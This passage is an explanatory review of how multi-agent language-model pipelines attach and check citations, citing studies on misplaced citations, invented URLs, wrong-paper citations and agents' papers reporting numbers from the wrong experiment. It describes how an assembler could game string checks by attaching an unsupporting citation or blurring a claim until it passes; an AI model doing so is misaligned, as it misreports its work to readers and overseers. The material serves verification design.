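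Which method requires less reading depends on where the evidence is. If it lies within the top 3 of 20 blocks, the model reads 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 blocks in total when adding one at a time, and 22 when halving. If the evidence extends down to the 15th block, adding takes 120 and halving takes 41. BLIP therefore starts by adding and switches to halving partway, after about the eighth block if there are 20.

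For an assembler, the more relevant difference may be timing. Lin and colleagues' models named their sources after the answer existed, while an assembler that must cite sources usually writes its markers along with the text. This makes the markers more likely to reflect what the model used, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Planted words and misplaced citations

Nobody can tell from the output alone whether a correct citation is also faithful, so Wallat and colleagues propose testable consequences of faithfulness. If a researcher alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the model should either change its statement or fall back on other evidence or its own memory. If the researcher adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

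Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite a different passage if the phrase it had cited were added there. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to give answers with citations. The model answered real user questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The model seems much more likely to cite a passage with matching words if the passage is also on the right subject.

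These figures include only the 63% to 70% of reruns in which the phrase appeared again. Khan and Bhuyan, who repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model, argue against that filter. Even when they had planted nothing, the chosen words came back in 60% to 74% of answers because the model tended to give the same answer twice.

A more serious gap was the lack of a control. The model might have cited the altered passage anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract that possibility:

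attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The second term should be zero for a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited for the claim. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly, so a model that always picks its most probable token repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that claim. The controls confirmed this, so the rates of 9% to 15% on Wikipedia-based questions and 3% on web text need no correction. The control rate for a random passage was small but not zero, at 17 citations in 7,625 runs.

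The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because the model had cited them, so the control rate was 100% when they counted a citation of the passage anywhere in the answer. With planted words, the rate was 79% to 90%, which means that planting them made a citation 10 to 21 percentage points less likely. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the effect was positive again, at 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% is for this same kind of passage, so part of it could be an artefact, depending on how strictly they matched citations to statements.

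Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations more faithful. They used three existing search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Training rewarded each agent when its final answer matched a reference answer. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search, but none of the three earned any for citing the right passage.

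All four models received the same five passages and the same prompt. Search-R1's rate of misplaced citations differed from the original model's by −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points across the four sets of questions, and ReSearch's by −1.6 to +0.8. None of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search's rate was slightly higher than the original model's on every set, but only the 3.0-point increase on web text was significant.

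The training produced no detectable gain, but the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, enough to halve the original model's 14.0% rate on one of the Wikipedia sets. The agents' developers had also trained them to run their own searches over several rounds, whereas Khan and Bhuyan gave them fixed passages. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the questions in one set, possibly because it would normally have searched again.

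The meaning of a moved citation is also debatable. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage does contain words from the claim, and that the prompt tells the model to answer from the passages. A model that cites the altered passage could therefore be following the prompt, if clumsily. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits. It fits poorly when the planted words are a fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the", which supports nothing. They also always put the planted words at the end of the passage, where models may pay particular attention.

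In a multi-agent system, this kind of overlap arises without an experimenter planting it, because agents on neighbouring subtasks read some of the same pages and repeat the same names and phrases in their sub-results. If R2 contains the usual withdrawal rate and R1 happens to contain the words "comparable trials", a marker for S3 could end up on R1 alone.

### Removing sources that agree

Removing a source and rerunning the task seems a more direct way to find out whether the model used it. If S3 disappears when source R2 is removed, S3 depended on R2. If S3 stays, the model may still have used R2.

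Suppose again that both R2 and R4 give 12% as the usual withdrawal rate, and that the assembler writes S3 whenever it has R1 and at least one of them:

| Sub-results supplied | S3 appears |
|---|---|
| R1, R2 and R4 | Yes |
| R1 and R4 (R2 removed) | Yes |
| R1 and R2 (R4 removed) | Yes |
| R2 and R4 (R1 removed) | No |
| R1 (R2 and R4 removed) | No |

The outcome f is 1 if S3 appears and 0 if not. The measured effect of a sub-result is f with everything supplied minus f without that sub-result. This is 1 − 1 = 0 for both R2 and R4. A researcher who removed one sub-result at a time would conclude that S3 depends on R1 alone, and that the 12% came from the model's training or had no source. The researcher would have to remove R2 and R4 together to find that S3 depends on at least one of them being present.

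The removal test fails on the best-supported findings, because a finding that several agents return independently is least affected by removing any one of them. Wallat and colleagues' conditions account for this. A model that cited R2 faithfully may switch to R4 when R2 is removed, and a model that already knows the capital of Germany can answer without the passage on Berlin.

In its final stage, BLIP deletes sentences one after another, which gives a different but equally partial selection. It works backwards from the end of the text and deletes each sentence whose removal leaves the answer intact. With the sub-results in the order R1, R2, R4, it would delete R4 first, since R2 still supplies the figure, and would then have to keep R2. The result, R1 and R2, is sufficient and minimal, but if R4 had come before R2, BLIP would have kept R4 instead. Lin and colleagues recognise that a text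 can contain several minimal selections, and they extended BLIP to look for more than one. In their main example, a police file names the same officer in an internal report, a court record and a summary.

Removing a source to test its importance can also give it too much credit. Suppose two more agents return R5, which questions the 12%, and R6, which confirms it. Without R6, a cautious assembler might leave out S3, so R6 would appear essential. Yet R1 and R2 would have been enough if R5 had been absent.

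The thorough solution is to test every combination of sub-results. The difference each sub-result makes can then be averaged over every order of adding them, which gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. In the example with R1, R2 and R4, R1 gets two thirds of the credit and R2 and R4 get a sixth each, so neither source of the 12% gets zero credit. But three sub-results have eight combinations to test, and ten have 1,024.

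An alternative that takes less work is to group sub-results that contain the same claim and remove each group as a whole. This would correctly show that S3 depends on R2 and R4 together, but not whether the two are separate evidence. If both agents took the 12% from the same web page, an error on that page would invalidate both sub-results, and someone could discover the shared source only by following the links from R2 and R4 to their source documents.

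## How a citation requirement is built into the pipeline

Checking whether R2 and R4 took the 12% from the same web page requires a record of which page each agent used. Agents keep this record only if the builder asks for it before the run. An instruction in the assembler's prompt to cite sources comes too late, because the agents have finished by then and the assembler never received the pages.

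A full citation requirement therefore specifies two records. Each agent returns one with its sub-result, and the assembler returns another with the report.

### What each agent returns

The agent's record needs an identifier, the claims in the sub-result, the source document for each claim, a verbatim span from that document and a support status. R1 contains two claims, so each gets its own number. Suppose that R1 comes from the published report of the trial (D1) and R2 from a review of earlier trials (D2). The records could look like this:

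| Identifier | R1.1 | R1.2 | R2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The trial enrolled 412 patients | 31 patients withdrew | Comparable trials lose 12% of patients |
| Source document | D1, page 3 | D1, page 7 | D2, page 2 |
| Verbatim span | "We enrolled 412 patients" | "31 withdrew before the final visit" | "on average, 12% of patients dropped out" |
| Support status | Supported | Supported | Supported |

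The agent has to copy the span exactly so that a program can search for it in the document. The status should stay "unchecked" until a separate checker has compared the claim with the span, because if the agent fills in this field itself, "supported" only records the agent's own assertion.

Figures often need more context than a short span provides. *FINNEXTASSIST* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system for company analysis that stores each piece of evidence with its reporting period, unit or currency, filing identifier, page number, position in the table and web address. In the trial example, a similar field could record the length of each trial. If R4 put the usual withdrawal rate at 5% because it covered much shorter trials, the assembler would find the reason in the record.

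Ordinary code can check that a record is complete before the assembler reads it. The mining prototype in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* checks every tool result against a fixed format and logs it before a model receives it. Its designers state that they have not run a controlled evaluation. They report only the cost and speed of four queries, which cost $0.28 to $0.42 and took 70 to 130 seconds each.

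The record also has to be stored somewhere. Anthropic advises developers to let agents save some results, such as code, reports and charts, in external storage and pass only a short reference to the orchestrator. This reduces how much information is lost on the way, and the orchestrator doesn't use tokens to copy long outputs. Anthropic bases this advice on experience and gives no measurement of the effect.

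A stored file supports a citation requirement mainly by keeping R1 exactly as the agent wrote it, so a checker can compare S1 with the original instead of the orchestrator's paraphrase. The builder has to make sure that nobody can overwrite the file after the assembler has cited it. The assembler also has to open the file, since with only a reference it could cite R1 without having read it. The log records whether it opened the file.

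### What the assembler returns

The assembler's record lists the claims in the report and gives each one its identifiers, a span from the sub-result and a relation. For S1 to S3, it could look like this:

| Statement | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The trial enrolled 412 patients | About 7.5% of the trial's patients withdrew | The trial's withdrawal rate, about 7.5%, is below the 12% usual in comparable trials |
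| Cited claims | R1.1 | R1.1, R1.2 | R1.1, R1.2, R2.1 |
| Span in the sub-result | "The trial enrolled 412 patients" | "The trial enrolled 412 patients; 31 withdrew" | The same span as for S2, plus "Comparable trials lose 12% of patients" |
| Relation | Quotation | Inference | Inference |
| Calculation | None | 31 / 412 = 0.075 | 0.075 < 0.12 |

The claim for S3 is longer than the sentence in the report because it has to make sense without S2 in front of it.

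The relations come from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, who trained a model to put a tag after each factual sentence. The tag names a source document, a sentence in that document and one of three relations:

- Quotation: the statement copies the source's wording, with small grammatical changes at most.
- Compression: the statement condenses one or more source sentences.
- Inference: the statement is a conclusion that follows from the source but does not appear in it.

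"The trial was maker-funded and unreplicated" would be a compression of R3, but none of S1 to S3 is a compression. A sentence can have several links with different relations, for example if it quotes one source and draws a conclusion from another. The label also helps a checker choose a method. The checker only needs to compare wording for S1, but must do arithmetic for S2.

Models can easily produce records in the right format but have much more trouble filling them in correctly. Wei and colleagues built a dataset of about 22,600 questions with source documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed the tags, and human annotators and experts checked them. On the test questions, a model's tag entry counted as correct only if the document, the sentence and the relation all matched the reference. The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's entries that were in the reference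 and R is the share of reference entries that the model found.

A language model also rated the tags for each relation from 0 to 5:

| Model | Valid format | F1 | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.85% | 20.05 | 2.56 | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 99.85% | 17.88 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 42.92 | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 32.53 | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
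| GenProve (Qwen3-8B after training) | 99.85% | 51.21 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |

GPT-5 could have scored an F1 of 17.88 even if most of its citations were useful, because the score penalises a model for citing a different sentence that supports the claim equally well, or for choosing the right sentence and the wrong label. When Wei and colleagues compared only the documents, GenProve's score rose to 92.43. The trained model therefore nearly always found the right document and lost most of its points on sentences and labels.

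Every model in the table did worst on inference. Labelling may explain part of this, because a model scored zero for a relation that was in the reference but that it never used. Still, S2 and S3 are both inferences, and an assembler exists largely to draw conclusions that no single agent could, so the citations that readers most need help with are probably the least reliable.

Wei and colleagues first trained the model on example answers and then rewarded it for matching both the reference text and the reference tags. When they removed the reward for matching the text, F1 rose from 51.21 to 60.32, but the answers resembled the references much less and the overall rating fell from 3.14 to 2.71. Optimising only for citation scores may therefore improve the citations while making the answers worse.

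### Rules for the hard cases

A claim computed from several sub-results should cite every input and include the calculation. If R2 and R4 both give 12%, the record should mark them as alternatives, as a how-provenance expression would. GenProve's tags can't mark alternatives because they form a flat list.

It's safer if the model doesn't do the arithmetic. FinNextAssist has separate functions for ratios, returns, currency conversion and similar calculations, and the model chooses which function to call. For S2, code would divide 31 by 412 and store the formula with the result.

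When agents report conflicting figures, the pipeline needs a rule that keeps the rejected figure visible. FinNextAssist resolves discrepancies by preferring the more authoritative source, which is sensible if a news article and an official filing give different revenue for the same year. That rule would work poorly for withdrawal rates of 12% and 5%, since both could be right about different trials, so the assembler should report both figures and cite both agents. GenProve's relations apply only when the source supports the statement, so a builder would need to add a label such as "contradicts" to link R4 to S3.

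Connecting sentences don't need citations. GenProve's prompt exempts phrases like "In conclusion" and sentences that only describe the answer's structure. But the assembler decides which sentences count as connecting, so it can exempt a claim that needs a citation. "Reassuringly, few patients dropped out" sounds like a transition but contains a claim about the number of dropouts and a judgment about it. If the assembler has to label each exempt sentence as connecting, a checker can read those sentences separately and tell deliberate omissions from forgotten citations.

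The last case is a fact that the assembler adds itself, such as the European approval in S5. Wei and colleagues' prompt forbids this by telling the model to answer only from the supplied documents. A model can break that rule, and a strict ban may lead it to attach a citation that doesn't belong. Alternatively, the builder can allow "assembler" as a source, with the status "unsupported", and then delete the statement, print it with a warning or send an agent to look for evidence. Material from the user's request should have its own identifier for the same reason.

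### Citing while writing

Most systems have the assembler write its citations as it writes the text. *SQuAI* (Besrour, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four agents that answers scientific questions from 2.3 million papers. The last agent combines the evidence and is instructed to put at least one citation in every factual sentence and to rephrase or remove unsupported claims. Its prompt includes three worked examples of correct and incorrect citations. The agent must also extract the sentences that support each claim so that users can read them next to the answer.

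Besrour and colleagues present these citations as a way to strengthen faithfulness, but their tests don't isolate that effect. A language model graded whether the answers agreed with the evidence, and both SQuAI and an ordinary RAG system scored above 0.95 out of 1. SQuAI's advantage came from more relevant answers and evidence. They didn't measure whether each citation marker was attached to the right claim.

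The prompt also includes an instruction for the agent to cite diverse sources and not rely heavily on one document. This may help with broad questions, but it could lead an assembler to cite a weaker source just for variety.

A developer can use a vendor's interface for part of this work. Anthropic's interface splits the supplied documents into sentences, or accepts pieces the developer has already cut, which could be sub-results. The model writes its citations in a standard format, and software turns each one into the quoted text and its location. In Anthropic's example, a document describes the colours of grass and sky. The citation for the answer "blue" contains the sentence "The sky is blue.", the document's number and the character positions 20 to 36.

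Anthropic's developer documentation page *Citations* says that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The model therefore can't cite an R7 that nobody supplied, and it can't misquote R3, because software extracts the quotation. However, a valid pointer may not support the claim. The guarantee would still hold if S4 ("The result has been confirmed") pointed to "the result has not been replicated". Anthropic also reports that recall and precision were higher in its tests than with prompting alone, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

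In its instructions for extracting data, Anthropic tells developers to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface guarantees neither. Anthropic also warns against asking for only JSON, a common format for structured data, because such a request succeeds but may return few or no citations.

That complicates a citation requirement, because JSON is an obvious format for the assembler's record. Anthropic recommends asking the model for one line per field and having code build the structured data from those lines. An assembler could do the same, writing one claim per line.

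### Citing after writing

In the research system Anthropic described in June 2025, a separate agent adds the citations at the end. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more research. When it has enough, the system passes everything to a CitationAgent, which reads the documents and the finished report and finds where citations belong.

This lets the lead agent write without managing identifiers. The CitationAgent can also cite source documents directly, because it reads them as well as what other agents wrote about them. However, it wasn't involved in the writing, so it can look for text that supports a claim but can't determine where the claim came from. If R2 and R4 both contain 12%, it can't determine which one the lead agent used. Citations from this step are therefore post-rationalised even when they are accurate.

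Anthropic writes that the step ensures proper attribution of all claims, but doesn't publish a test of it. The company did use a language model to grade reports on several criteria, including whether the cited sources match the claims, but the article gives no scores for that criterion. It also doesn't specify what the CitationAgent does with a claim like S5 when none of the documents supports it.

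### Choosing the evidence before writing

The assembler can also choose its evidence first and write only from that. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work into three steps:

1. The model copies relevant spans from the documents. A program searches for each span and discards any that it cannot find.
2. The model sorts the spans into groups, one for each planned sentence, and puts the groups in order.
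3. The model writes one sentence at a time from the next group of spans and the sentences so far.

The last step looks for the sentence with the highest probability p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁ … sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁), where s is a sentence and C is a group of spans. The citations for a sentence are the spans in its group. In the trial example, "31 withdrew" and "enrolled 412 patients" would form the group for S2. S5 would have no group, so the plan would not include it.

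Human raters compared this method with ALCE, an earlier method in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. They rated a version that does the planning and writing in one call. The last column gives the average length of the cited text per sentence in the automatic evaluation:

| Task and method | Fully supported sentences | Time to check | Cited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, ALCE | 87.6% | 59 seconds | 2,153 tokens |
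| Answering questions, Attribute First | 94.4% | 35 seconds | 48 tokens |
| Summarising, ALCE | 89.3% | 47 seconds | 844 tokens |
| Summarising, Attribute First | 79.9% | 22 seconds | 75 tokens |

Checking took much less time with Attribute First on both tasks. The support figures are harder to compare. ALCE has an advantage because it cites whole documents, which are more likely than short spans to contain whatever a sentence needs. But when answering questions, ALCE left 26.9% of its sentences uncited, while Attribute First left none. If the raters had counted uncited sentences as failures, ALCE could hardly have scored 87.6%, so that figure probably covers only cited sentences or comes from a sample with fewer uncited ones.

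The lower score in summarising also shows a weakness in the method, which is that the model can still use text outside the chosen spans because it sees the text around them. Slobodkin and colleagues found that about 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and that the missing details were often in the same or a neighbouring sentence of the source. A reader could find those details quickly, but an automatic check of the span alone would reject the sentence. The method also needs more computation because it calls the model several times.

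In a stricter version, the model writes placeholders that code fills in. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, gave models structured data, such as basketball statistics, and asked them to write field names in place of values. For S1, the model would write "The trial enrolled {R1.enrolled} patients" and a program would insert 412. A placeholder can also contain a calculation, so S2 could divide one field by another and keep a reference to both.

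The researchers judged every reference in summaries of 20 basketball games. GPT-3.5 chose the right field 99.77% of the time and GPT-4 99.52%. A simple program that searched the finished text for values from the data and linked them to their fields was right in only 35.40% and 46.10% of cases, respectively, because the same number can occur in many fields. A model that adds citations afterwards can use context and should do much better than this program, but it faces the same ambiguity.

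Placeholders sometimes fail, but the failures are visible. In the tests on biographies and basketball games, up to 4% of texts contained a reference that the program could not fill, so it printed "undefined" instead. People checked the texts about 20% faster on average when they could see the references.

The 99% accuracy applies only to the placeholders, not to the words the model writes around them. The agents would also have to return separate fields that the placeholders can refer to.

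For text that doesn't fit into fields, code can insert whole quotations. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, describes Matt Yeung's Deterministic Quoting pattern, in which the system copies passages from the source so that the model can't alter them. Willison calls it a great idea but says that it takes complicated prompts and code, and that Anthropic's interface now handles the difficult parts.

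### From the claim to the document

The sub-result must support the claim, and the source document must support the sub-result. If R1 misstates the number of patients in D1, the error can be found only by comparing R1 with D1. S4 fails the first requirement because it contradicts R3, even if R3 matches its source document.

A builder who supplies sub-results to Anthropic's interface is therefore guaranteed valid pointers to those sub-results, but not to the documents they are based on. The agents could also use the interface when they read their documents, which would give the system valid pointers at both stages.

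If a claim matches its sub-result 95% of the time, a sub-result matches its document 95% of the time, and the errors are unrelated, both links hold in only about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.95). The last agent in SQuAI avoids this added loss by reading the full papers and citing them directly. That is practical with a few selected papers, but it gives up much of the benefit of having agents condense what they read.

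The second link also shows whether two agents provide independent evidence. When R2 and R4 both give 12%, the provenance of S3 is R1 · (R2 + R4), which makes either of them seem dispensable. But if both agents read the review D2, replacing each sub-result with its document gives:

D1 · (D2 + D2)

If D2 turns out to be wrong, setting it to 0 makes the whole expression 0, and S3 has no support left. Two agents found the figure, but both found it in D2. If R4 had come from a separate study, D4, the expression would be D1 · (D2 + D4), and S3 would still have support without D2.

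Agents may often use the same documents. Anthropic found that when its lead agent gave short, vague instructions, some agents ran the same searches as others. Dividing the work more clearly reduces this overlap but may not remove it.

A program can detect a shared document by comparing addresses or text. It's harder to detect that D4 is a news article that took its 12% from D2, so the record should include a document's own source where the agent can find it. The assembler also shouldn't write "two sources agree" merely because it has two identifiers, since neither R2 nor R4 supports that claim about the sources. Even if the documents are separate, two agents that run on the same model could misread them in the same way.

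### When a claim fails

In FinNextAssist, each item in a report has a value, its evidence and a pass-or-fail test of the value against that evidence. Depending on the item, the test may require an exact number, a correct formula, matching dates or a proper source. The component that assembles the report checks that every item has a complete trail of evidence and that related figures agree, for example that the parts add up to the total. A claim that fails a check also needs a defined next step.

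Items that fail go back to the reasoning component, which can revise them for up to two rounds. FinNextAssist then marks any that still fail as unsupported and releases the report.

In the trial example, the loop would probably repair S4 in the first round, because R3 contains the correct information. Rewording cannot fix S5, because none of the sub-results mentions approval. S5 would end up marked as unsupported unless an agent found new evidence.

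The limit on rounds saves money and protects against a checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly accepts an unsupported claim 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that the claim passes in the original attempt or one of two revisions is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. More rounds would raise that chance. The assembler may also make a claim vaguer until it passes, for example by changing "is approved in Europe" to "may be available in some countries".

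Li and colleagues report that the full system answered 77.39% of 50 financial questions correctly, compared with 56.71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it is built on. On a larger test of company reports, its score fell from 48.5 to 42.7 when they removed the two agents that prepare tables and mixed data. But they didn't switch off the revision loop or report how many items it repaired or marked as unsupported, so their results give no reason to prefer two rounds to one or three.

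Whether to mark or delete a failed claim depends on the report. FinNextAssist fills in a fixed template, so readers expect an entry for every item and an explicit "unsupported" is useful. A short account of a drug trial would read better without S5, but readers wouldn't learn that the question of approval is open.

Deleting a claim can also change the meaning of nearby sentences. S3 begins with "This", which refers to the withdrawal rate in S2. If S2 failed and the system removed it, "This" would refer to the 412 patients in S1. The system therefore has to recheck the neighbouring claims after each deletion, and it should keep the deleted claim on record with the reason for its removal.

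## Checking citations by exact matching

A system has to test a claim before sending it back for revision or marking it as unsupported. Ordinary code can do part of this testing without a language model. It takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can only compare strings and numbers, not interpret them.

### Six checks on the trial report

The easiest check is whether code can read the assembler's record and find every required field. Wei and colleagues' tests showed that models rarely fail this check.

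Next, code splits the report into sentences and looks up each one in the record. Every sentence needs a citation or a label that exempts it, such as "connecting". S5 ("The drug is approved in Europe") has neither, so it fails.

To check identifiers, code looks for each one in the list of sub-results. All the identifiers in the trial report are there.

To check a quoted span, code searches R1 for the words that the assembler presents as copied from it. The search should ignore trivial differences such as line breaks and quotation mark style, but allowing more than that is risky. "The result has been replicated" keeps 30 of the 34 characters in "the result has not been replicated", so a search that accepts an 85% match would accept a quotation with the opposite meaning.

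The same search works on the agents' records, which contain spans from source documents. Those records also give each document's address, which code can look for in the log of pages the agent fetched. If the address isn't there, the agent may have taken it from a link on another page, or the model may have made it up. The same page can have several addresses, so the code has to account for redirects and remove tracking parameters before it compares them.

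Numbers take the most work to check because a report can round or combine them. The 412 in S1 occurs in R1, and the 12% in S3 occurs in R2. The 7.5% in S2 doesn't occur in any sub-result, so S2 can pass only if its record includes the calculation, which is 31 / 412. Code confirms that R1 contains both numbers, does the division and gets 7.52%. The 7.5% is within a reasonable tolerance of half a unit in the last decimal place, or 0.05 percentage points, so S2 passes.

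If the agents fetched every page that their records name, the results are:

| Check | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record parses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Citation or exemption | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Identifiers exist | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | No citation |
| Spans occur verbatim | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | No citation |
| Addresses in the log | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | No citation |
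| Numbers | Pass | Pass, with calculation | Pass, with calculation | No numbers | No numbers |

S4 ("The result has been confirmed") contradicts R3 but passes every check, because R3 exists and contains the span "the result has not been replicated" word for word. The assembler could have chosen the shorter span "been replicated", which also matches exactly and appears to support S4. As a simple precaution, code can expand each span to the full sentence before a person or a model judges it.

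The check on calculations has a similar weakness. "About 7.5% of patients died" would pass with the calculation 31 / 412, since the numbers are in R1 and the division is right.

Code can also list the claims in the sub-results that no statement cites. Suppose R3.1 is about the maker's funding and R3.2 is about the missing replication. S4 cites only R3.2, so R3.1 goes on the list, and someone can ask why the report leaves out the funding. The list will also contain many details that the assembler was right to omit.

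These checks can backfire if the system returns the errors to the assembler and runs no other checks. The assembler could respond to "S5 has no citation" by adding [R3] and copying any sentence from R3 as the span. S5 would then pass even if that sentence did not support it, and the lack of support would be harder to spot than before. It is therefore especially important to check whether citations added during revision support their claims.

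### Dividing the work between code and a model

*GRADS* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which code checks a draft before any model judges it. Its agents write difficult research questions and answers to train other models. One agent drafts an answer and a list of claims for grading it. Each claim gives the number of an entry in a log that the system never edits or deletes, and a quotation of under 400 characters from that entry.

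Code compares the quotation with the entry and rejects any paraphrase. It also checks that references lead to real entries and that the scoring weights add up. If a draft fails, the agent gets back a list of the exact defects.

Drafts that pass go to two model verifiers. One judges whether the evidence entails each claim, and the other judges whether each step of reasoning is necessary. Their instructions include a list of what code has already checked, which they are not to check again. The system never prompts a model to add up weights, count claims or search for a string, tasks that code does more reliably.

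A claim that is purely an inference can have an empty quotation, so the string comparison doesn't apply to it. The verifiers would probably have to judge S3 this way, without a quotation, even though models cited worst on inferences in Wei and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues measured how hard the finished questions were and how much they helped in training, so their results don't show how many errors the code catches.

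### Addresses that never existed

Someone who has only the finished report can't consult the log of fetched pages, so they have to test the addresses on the web. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this for ten commercial systems that had answered 100 research questions. They sent a request to every address in the answers and, when a request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a failed address as stale if it had a saved copy and as invented if it didn't.

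The share of addresses that were invented ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for the deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Including stale addresses, between 5.4% and 18.5% failed. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Two of the ten were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the models that ran a simpler search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its own, less than the average for the simpler systems. The gap may therefore reflect Gemini's agent more than deep research agents in general.

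Whether an address counts as invented depends on some debatable choices. Many academic publishers refuse automated requests, so Rao and colleagues did not count refusals as failures. When they opened a sample of 383 refused addresses in a real browser, 99.7% led to working sites, although most still blocked access to the page. The archive is also incomplete, so a real page will look invented if it has gone offline and was never saved. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds overall but acknowledge that this error raises them.

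They also turned the check into a tool called urlhealth and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of failing addresses in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because sites blocked or rate-limited requests. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, for up to 14 rounds.

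Rao and colleagues also suggest restricting models to citing the addresses of pages they actually visited. Code can enforce this rule by comparing each cited address with the system's fetch log. This check is stricter than urlhealth, because an address can work even if no agent ever opened it. It also avoids the problem of blocked requests, because the code only has to read the log.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

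*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined 4,863 citations from three models answering unsolved biomedical questions with ten search tools. Only about 35 (0.7%) pointed to a record that did not exist. The first count was more than ten times higher because it treated requests that the databases had rejected for exceeding rate limits as missing records. An existence check therefore has to distinguish a missing record from a rejected request.

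Jeong then had GLM-5.1, one of the three models under test, read the title and abstract of each cited record. Of 4,649 citations that led to a real record, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. Jeong calls this last group wrong-paper citations.

In one of them, a model wrote that mRNA vaccines remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an eye-medicine study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial in its text, so only the identifier was wrong. Checking the fetch log would catch this error if the agent had never retrieved the eye study, but not if the study had turned up in one of its searches.

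The shares depend on which model judges the citations. Claude Opus 4.7 judged that 10.6% of citations pointed to the wrong paper and 28.1% had partial support. If those figures cover the same citations, about 61% would have full support, compared with 37.4% under GLM-5.1. The boundary between partial and full support therefore seems much less certain than the finding that a sizeable share of citations point to the wrong paper.

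A non-expert also read 50 citations, chosen to include many disputed cases, and marked 6 as wrong-paper citations. GLM-5.1 had marked 18 and Opus 4.7 had marked 11. Either the models are too strict or the reader accepted papers just because they were on the right topic. Jeong leaves this open until medical experts have judged the citations.

The result doesn't seem to be due to the judge reading only abstracts, since a second judgment of 149 citations with the full text gave a wrong-paper rate of 16.1%. Reading only abstracts could have made the judge too strict, because a paper may support a claim only in its main text.

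A model can also cite real papers that don't support its claims. More than 99% of the citations from both DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 existed, but GLM-5.1 classified 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's real citations and 20.2% of Qwen3.6's as wrong-paper.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Automatic checks on numbers are older than language models. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) mentions two from psychology. Statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics in a paper, and its developers found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers they examined. GRIM finds averages that are impossible for the number of participants. For example, if 20 people each give a whole-number score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 can't be right. But these tools compare a paper only with itself, so they can't determine whether a plausible number came from the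 experiment the sentence describes.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues could investigate this because a public benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, saved every file that its agents produced. Nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems and wrote a paper on each. The benchmark's judge, a language model, failed 114 of the 135 papers on research integrity. It found many mismatches between papers and the work behind them but few signs of deliberate cheating. Papers failed 52% of the checks for consistency with the code and 38% of the checks for traceable numbers, but only 1% of the checks for results typed directly into the code.

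The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand:

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity in the paper | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Not found | No file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the program extracted it by mistake | 45 |

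That leaves 53 unsupported numbers. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but as values of something else. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate this share at 81% after adjusting for how they drew the sample. In one case, an agent reported a standard deviation as if it were the error itself. In another, a paper gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but the only matching value in the files was a time in seconds. The other 6 unsupported numbers, in the "not found" group, weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it.

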